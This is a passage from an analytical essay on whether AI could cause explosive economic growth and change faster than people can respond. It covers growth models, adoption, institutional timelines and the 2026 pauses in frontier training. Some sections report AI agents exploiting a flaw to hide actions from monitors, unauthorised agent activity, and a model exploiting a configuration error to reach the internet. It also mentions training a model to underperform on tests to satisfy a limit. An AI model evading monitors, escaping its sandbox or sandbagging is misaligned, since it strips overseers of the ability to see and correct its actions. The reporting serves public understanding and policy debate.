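No large economy has sustained growth of 30%, but growth has sped up enormously before. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained this with two assumptions. Technology limits how many people the land can feed, and population rises to that limit. More people also have more ideas, and a million people can use an idea as easily as a thousand can. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate, and population grows twice as fast:

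dP/dt = kP²

This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so it leads to a finite-time singularity. Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years and found it held for most of history. The population figures in DeLong (1998) show the rough pattern.

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
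| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| 1 to 1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1850 to 1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |

World output accelerated even more than population because people also became richer. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, output doubled over the thousand years up to the year 1000. Later doublings took about 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15.

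#### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000) fitted the same history with a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, separated by fairly sudden jumps. The hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every quarter of a million years, and the farming economy about every 900 years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson writes that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, sixty times as fast as farming, and may still be speeding up towards a doubling time of six years.

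If another growth mode arrived and the speed-up was again between 60-fold and 250-fold, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that within about a century the economy will move, in less than five years, to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster. But this extrapolates from only two transitions, which can show that such a jump is possible but provide very little information about when another might come or how large it would be.

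#### Bad data and a missing half-century

Nobody counted the world's population or measured its output in the year 1, so figures for both are estimates. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argues in detail against relying on these estimates. In a comment under it, someone who had built a statistical model of long-run growth concedes that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may add little to ordinary argument.

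The table of population growth shows how much the errors in the population estimates matter. In the table, growth slows sharply after the year 1, which contradicts Kremer's model. But if the population that year was 85 million instead of 170 million, growth sped up, from about 0.05% a year in the millennium before to 0.11% in the millennium after. If it was 340 million, the population fell over the next thousand years.

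The figures for output are weaker still. Where DeLong lacked direct evidence of output per person, he estimated it from population growth, using a relationship that Hanson describes as valid from roughly 1850 to 1950. The output series is therefore partly derived from the population series, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

The other objection is that growth stopped accelerating during the second half of the twentieth century, a period with much better data. *Hyperbolic growth* puts the doubling after 1975 at 20 years and the next one at more than 20, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-run trend. This is a serious failure for Kremer's curve but less of a problem for Hanson, who expects steady growth within a mode.

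David Roodman, who modelled long-run growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. He thinks the current slowdown may be different and that nobody can be sure. This pattern makes a new acceleration conceivable, but identifying something that would cause one would be much better evidence.

Tom Davidson proposed such a cause in a 2021 report, also for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop ended in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers and robots even if it doesn't raise more children. Unlike simple extrapolation,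 this account explains both the long acceleration and its end. It also makes the forecast depend on whether machines can replace workers, which we cannot determine from history.

### Why output could buy its own workers

In standard growth theory, output depends on capital (machines and buildings), labour and technology. An economy can invest more in machines, but with a fixed number of workers each additional machine adds less than the last. If machines could do everything that workers do, this limit would disappear, and output would be proportional to capital alone:

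Y = AK

Output is Y = AK, where K is capital and A is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a share d of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sA − d.

Full automation alone may not produce very fast growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that capital is worth about 2.5 years of output, so a dollar of capital produces about 40 cents of output a year. With these values, an economy that ran entirely on machines would grow at only 3% a year. To grow at 30%, it would need each dollar's worth of machines to produce $1.75 a year, more than four times as much as now. If it invested half its output, 70 cents would be enough for the same growth.

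Explosive growth therefore also requires machines to become much cheaper or more productive. If A rose by 10% a year, output would grow by about 13% a year at first and by 30% a year after about twelve years. Growth would speed up because more productive machines would build still more machines. If automated researchers kept raising A, the economy could accelerate very quickly.

In a 2017 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation. They divided the production of goods and of ideas into tasks. In their model, growth can become explosive if AI takes over all the tasks in both, but tasks that people still do can hold growth back.

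Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, gave three reasons to expect faster growth. If output can buy AI workers, doubling output could double both capital and the workforce, which, together with the additional ideas, would more than double output again. The AI workforce could also grow far faster than any human population. And if automation took only a few years, the economy would gain all its benefits in that time. After reviewing nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, they concluded that tenfold faster growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour. But they thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how quickly the economy could expand its supply of land, energy and capital.

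Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines these ideas in one simulation. Investment buys computing power, computing power makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more work, and the additional output pays for more investment. The model includes the cost of adjusting to rapid investment. Users can change its assumptions online to find out which ones matter most, but its forecasts can be no better than the figures they enter.

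### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti's main objection is that bottlenecks affect the whole economy, not just AI research. They compare production to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones notes that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if AI did some share s of today's economy with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by:

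(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. The formula applies when σ is below 1.

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid labour, a third of output | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of output | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

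The second row is a rough stand-in for all the work that a person can do remotely on a computer. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which infinite productivity in that work would enlarge the economy by less than a fifth. Spread over ten years, that would add less than two percentage points to annual growth. This is the strongest reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion in data centres would soon transform everything else.

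Jones and Tonetti use a fuller model in which automation also produces ideas, which lead to more automation. Fitted to American business since 1950, the model predicts that growth will rise only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. If they instead assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

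The slow scenario is uncertain, despite its exact figures. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks were automated in the past, which they call a "heroic measurement". They find that, across American business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also say that past data cannot show whether some tasks will always need people, so they simulate both possibilities.

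*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. But some optimists accept the weak-links argument and disagree about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) responds to a talk in which Jones's fastest scenario had 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he or she thinks automation will come earlier than Jones considers.

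The weak-link argument is convincing about partial automation but has little force against full automation. The economist William Nordhaus points out that output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. Jones and Tonetti's own examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. A good enough robot could do the wiring, but people may always want other people to teach small children and play football. That preference would also limit growth, and better machines would not change it.

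### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), Nordhaus looked for signs that an acceleration had begun. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" (computers and software), and the outcome depends on how easily one can replace the other, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth. If it is above 1, the economy shifts towards the input that is improving fastest, and growth rises without limit. With a σ of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

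Nordhaus first tested whether consumers were spending a rising share of their money on goods that were rapidly getting cheaper, which would make total consumption grow faster. In American data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, the share going to such goods fell slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

He then proposed six tests on the production side. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* adapted three of them and added others, and in July 2026 it reported on twelve indicators.

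| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, because it could point either way |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
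| Official figures miss large productivity gains | No | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to see when growth might pass 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity. In his model this happens when capital receives about 80% of all income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100. The share of information capital would take more than a century to rise far enough. An early reply in *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted some of the tests as evidence against a singularity soon. Based on economic arguments alone, the writer would have put the chance of one by 2100 somewhat below half.

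Stanford rates six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. It sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, both of which were rising long before modern AI. Stanford compares current values with what would be normal if each indicator had stayed level after 2010, so the continuation of an old trend can count as strong evidence. Growth in output and productivity, which an economic explosion would have to raise, remains ordinary.

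### How long adoption takes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Companies may release new models every few months, but people and institutions take much longer to change how they work. Adoption is especially slow in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, because users need to know how a system can fail.

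Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

The most important reply is that AI could do some of the work of adopting AI. An AI system can rewrite a company's software, train its staff and plan its new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory. A system that can do a whole job would also require less reorganisation than a tool that helps with part of one, because a company could assign it work much as it would assign work to a new employee. Entrepreneurs could also start firms that use AI throughout, which would put competitive pressure on older firms.

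This reply works best for office work and less well for delays caused by law, distrust or physical construction. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI system could draft a planning application in seconds, but a council might still take a year to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on people staying in charge of these decisions. They think people should and will, while many proponents of the Singularitarian thesis expect competition to erode that control.

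For physical work, the economy would need robots, which AI could also help design. If a factory staffed by robots could produce a copy of itself, robots included, every 2.6 years, the robot economy would grow by 30% a year. But it would also have to include the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply it, or those would limit its growth. Stanford's tracker measures progress towards such a closed loop by the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital instead of labour along the whole supply chain. The share would reach 100% if machines did everything. For electronics, it is flat or falling slightly.

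The argument for slow adoption is about the pace of change more than its eventual size. Jones adds that AI's effect could still be large even if it took 30 years. An economy transformed by 2056 would satisfy the timing claim, though people would have had a generation to adjust.

### What has happened so far

The share of American firms that report using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same US Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031, which is fast compared with the adoption of electricity. But a count of firms does not measure how much of their work AI does, so a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot could count as much as a bank that has automated a department.

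Weak links are easiest to see in software, because AI is unusually good at writing it. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. As a rough illustration, if coding was about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30%. Developers still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade someone to use it. The number of users also limits how much new software is worth releasing. The gap may not last, because better AI could take over more of these steps.

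In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than one year of ordinary American growth.

Economists disagree about whether national figures show more than this. Fortune (2026) describes an argument in February between Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. The US government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had kept growing, so each worker must have produced more than the earlier figures implied, and Brynjolfsson wrote that a productivity take-off was finally visible. Slok saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity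 or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven technology giants.

Slok allowed that AI might follow a J-curve, in which productivity looks worse at first, while companies spend money on reorganisation, and better later, when they see the benefit. This may be true, but it is a convenient explanation, since for some years it fits disappointing figures as well as good ones. Brynjolfsson helps to lead the Stanford project that in July found no break in productivity growth. The two positions are compatible, because one good year is too little data for a statistical test to detect a break, and it could also have causes other than AI.

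#### Ordinary growth before an explosion

Current growth figures would probably look much the same even if a growth explosion were coming. In a simulation based on American business, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which AI eventually takes over every task with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth explodes in the first and ends up at about 0.5% a year in the second, yet the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Nordhaus's simulated economy also grows at an unremarkable rate for decades. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence about growth in 2050, especially if AI research has not yet reached the threshold.

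The same figures are much better evidence about the near term. They count against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, and they make growth of 30% within a year or two very hard to believe. The data on software releases and adoption also show that large gains in a narrow skill can have small effects on what reaches customers. How long that will remain true is unclear from these data, because every firm in them still relies on people for the steps that AI cannot do.

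## What it would mean for change to outrun human experience

The most distinctive part of the Singularitarian thesis is that events will move faster than people can follow. Economic statistics are a poor test of this claim, because output can grow at an ordinary rate while laboratories produce more than anyone has time to read. The claim can mean that machines think faster than people, that nobody can foresee the outcome, or that events leave people and institutions too little time to respond. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

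### Machines that think faster than people

A company can get more thinking done by increasing an AI system's serial speed, meaning how fast it reasons, or by running more copies in parallel. Extra copies help with work that splits into separate pieces, but they help much less when each step depends on the result of the last.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagined virtual worlds inhabited by software minds. If extra computing power only adds inhabitants, no individual thinks any faster, although the larger society may produce more inventions each year. If it instead speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Hutter therefore distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing power, from an intelligence explosion. He thinks the first could happen without anyone, inside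 or outside, experiencing the second.

Physical experiments show the limits of both methods. Suppose an experiment takes 30 days because cells have to grow. A thousand copies of an AI scientist would still wait 30 days for the result. With a thousand laboratories, they could try a thousand variations at once, which might save some later rounds. But if they need ten rounds, each designed from the results of the one before, the series takes 300 days however many copies there are.

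A single AI scientist that thought a hundred times as fast as a person would experience each 30-day wait as more than eight years. It could use the time to plan the next experiment very carefully, but Hutter suspects that even a fast thinker can do only so much with limited information.

Forecasts of the "AI population" are therefore easy to misread as forecasts of faster thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability is growing about 25-fold a year, with a tenfold gain from efficiency multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain from more hardware. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The 25-fold figure measures growth in the total amount of thinking, which companies could achieve without making any single system faster.

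In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge distinguished a faster mind from a better one. He called a mind of human ability that runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought the important change would come from "strong superhumanity", which requires a mind that is better as well as faster.

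Timing people and machines on the same tasks can test whether machines think faster, and METR's tests show that on many tasks they already do. But pocket calculators have been faster than people at arithmetic for decades, so this meaning is too weak to support the thesis by itself. Stronger evidence would be a sharp fall in the time whole research projects take, from the first question to a confirmed result, in fields that depend on physical experiments.

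### An outcome that nobody can foresee

Vinge's barrier to prediction arises because people forecast with models of how human beings and their institutions behave. Once minds greater than human ones drive events, Vinge argued, "our models must be discarded", and people cannot build better ones because they cannot work out what a much more intelligent mind would do. He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had met the problem first. They could once set their unimaginable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now their best extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall" in the near future.

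It doesn't follow from being unable to predict what a mind will do that the outcome is unpredictable too. A chess player can be confident of losing to a strong program without being able to predict any of its moves. People might similarly predict that a superintelligence will achieve its goals without knowing how, but this helps only if they know what those goals are.

Hutter thinks some features of a successor world would be predictable even without that knowledge. If many software minds compete for limited computing power, those that seek more will tend to get it and make more copies of themselves. The population would eventually consist mostly of minds that want resources, whatever goals their designers had chosen. Because minds would be easy to copy and edit, they should also vary much more than people do.

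He also suggests studying AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would make the best possible decisions if it had unlimited computing power. Nobody could build AIXI, but researchers can prove theorems about its behaviour. If competition pushed real minds towards making the best possible decisions, the theorems might approximately describe them.

The prediction about resources depends on there being many competitors. Hutter acknowledges that a single mind, or a society under very strict government, could turn out quite differently. His argument cannot establish which of these will arise, and people would need to know that before they could tell whether the future will be good for them.

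Vinge did not treat the barrier as absolute either, since he predicted that superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows and would copy and merge parts of themselves. Hutter's objection refutes the claim that people can know nothing about a world after the Singularity, but it is much weaker against the claim that they cannot know the things they care about most.

On the other hand, Hutter also argues that a highly efficient virtual society might be meaningless to human observers, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it. They might be unable to recognise an intelligence explosion even while watching one. But such a society would still need electricity, factories and chips, which people could count for as long as they had access to them.

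A steady fall in how far ahead good forecasters can see would be better evidence of a barrier than a failed forecast, which would not establish one because forecasters also fail when nothing unusual is happening. For example, forecasters might at first beat simple guesses about events five years away, then only two years, and then only six months. Forecasting tournaments could test this by asking comparable questions at several distances every year. The general pace of AI has been fairly predictable so far, judging by the steady rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The experts who failed to foresee the 2025 gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad had mostly underestimated a trend.

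### Too little time to respond

Bostrom's three kinds of take-off matter mainly because they leave people different amounts of time to respond. A slow take-off, lasting decades or centuries, would let governments pass laws, see how they work and replace them. In a moderate take-off, lasting months or years, people could respond but would mostly have to rely on existing institutions and methods. A fast take-off, lasting minutes to days, could be over before most people had heard about it.

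Most AI researchers seem to expect something between Bostrom's slow and moderate cases. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. Both medians have stayed the same since 2016, even though the expected date of human-level machine intelligence has moved considerably.

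#### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries and technologies of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. If politics had accelerated too, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

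If everything accelerated equally, history would take the same course in less time, much as Hutter's virtual people would notice no change. The danger comes from uneven acceleration. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology develops over the actual hundred years, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, so people have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention, argue about it and decide what to do.

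MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that AI will bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They give a software feedback loop only about an even chance of producing accelerating progress, but their forecast does not depend on it, because they expect AI research effort to grow at least twelvefold a year even without the loop. Their argument is weak in moving from research effort to technology. A century of progress across all technology would need advances in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, and they accept that these fields would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

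#### How long people take

The table compares a few human processes with a world in which technology advances ten times as fast as it does now.

| Process | Time it takes | Equivalent progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of a meeting of US drug advisers | 15 days | 5 months |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years and 3 months | 33 years |
| A clinical trial that follows patients for five years | 5 years | 50 years |
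| The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, from the start of negotiations to entry into force | 21 years | 210 years |

Governments can shorten some of these periods. In 2020, the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the 15-day notice rule may have contributed to the delay. But notice is meant to give people time to read the evidence and object. Even if AI could summarise the evidence in seconds, people would still need time to decide whether to trust the summary. The five-year trial is even harder to shorten, because nobody can observe a drug's five-year effects in less than five years.

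In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison fits treaties better than emergencies, in which governments have sometimes acted within hours. AI could also help defenders. In the working paper GovAI summarised, Alan Chan and colleagues note that computer attacks and the defences against them could both speed up. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

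Slow adoption would give people more time to deal with most new technology. It would help least with weapons, because one group can cause great harm with a weapon long before it is widely used. A series of important decisions that came too late would be good evidence that events had outrun people's ability to respond. For instance, companies might keep replacing AI models before anyone had finished testing them, or laws might be obsolete by the day they took effect.

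### Output that people cannot check in time

Small cases of this kind already exist. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. A specialist who needed a week to check each one would take almost fourteen years to check them all. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For those, a mathematician mainly has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

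Supervising AI agents is harder than checking a proof, because the agents may try to avoid supervision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. After a broad review of its models' activity, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

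These cases show that machines can be very fast in particular areas, which is much less than a take-off. A backlog can grow without any acceleration, as it does when a factory makes 100 parts a day and its inspectors check only 50. A take-off would also require the output to help create better AI systems, which a theorem about prime numbers is unlikely to do. The monitoring failures are more relevant, because the same kinds of agent now do AI research, and people who can't see what the agents are doing may not notice when that research goes wrong.

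### Chan and colleagues' warning

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. This definition covers AI alone, so an intelligence explosion could happen without the rest of society changing at the same pace. More than 20 researchers wrote the paper, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

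Their most urgent claim is that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so governments that wait for clear proof may start too late. People could also gradually lose the ability to intervene, because as they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to fix them.

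Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain. AI might become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation remained slow. AI could also accelerate safety research. They concede that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely enough to detect, and leave that problem to future work.

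This complicates one of their proposals, which GovAI calls "a speed limit on capabilities growth". Governments would limit how much AI capabilities could increase within a given period. To do that they would have to measure capabilities, and every available measure has problems. METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models, and a company could satisfy a limit based on test scores by training a model to do worse on the tests. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. They therefore also want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their algorithms are improving, which governments would need to know before they could enforce any limit.

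### Whether people set the pace

The simplest reply to all three versions of the claim is that people decide how fast to build AI. In 2026, some of its builders began to say they should slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

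#### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It tightened its security and resumed training after 11 days, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better security and alignment (making the model reliably act as its developers intend). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

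The pauses were short relative to the trend. If time horizons double every four months and a company makes no progress during a pause, an 11-day pause leaves its horizon about 6% shorter than it would have been, and a six-week pause about 22% shorter. The real effect was probably smaller, since researchers could do other work during a pause. In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It had been collecting its evidence when Amodei published his September essay. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He also said that Anthropic had removed details of what was driving the acceleration, partly to keep other companies from copying it.

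Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, in its filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic also released new models in November. The blogger still accepts that the company probably postponed something, since a false statement in the filing would be legally risky.

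#### A compulsory wait

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei says Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei also wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Such a rule would have a modest effect at today's pace and a very large one during a take-off, because it would set a minimum time between models. If each new model takes six months, a 90-day wait would extend the cycle to nine months and reduce the number of cycles per year by a third. If automated research cut the six months to one week, companies could complete 52 cycles a year without the rule but fewer than four with it. The rule would also be easier to define than a limit on capabilities, because inspectors can measure days.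 But they would still have to decide which models count as new and which research counts as safety work, and companies would have good reason to stretch both definitions.

#### Competition and politics

Vinge predicted in 1993 that attempts to prohibit superhuman machines would fail. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The pauses show that a company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. They don't refute Vinge, because each was short enough for the company to remain among the leaders.

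Competition can also weaken a company's good intentions. Anthropic hopes to stay at the frontier and show other companies that responsible practices are possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy also encourages those companies to race towards superintelligence. Political support for mandatory limits is also weak. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

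Amodei opposes a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If a year or less is enough, the United States could slow down alone and might still keep its lead. Lifland thinks it will take many years, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that.
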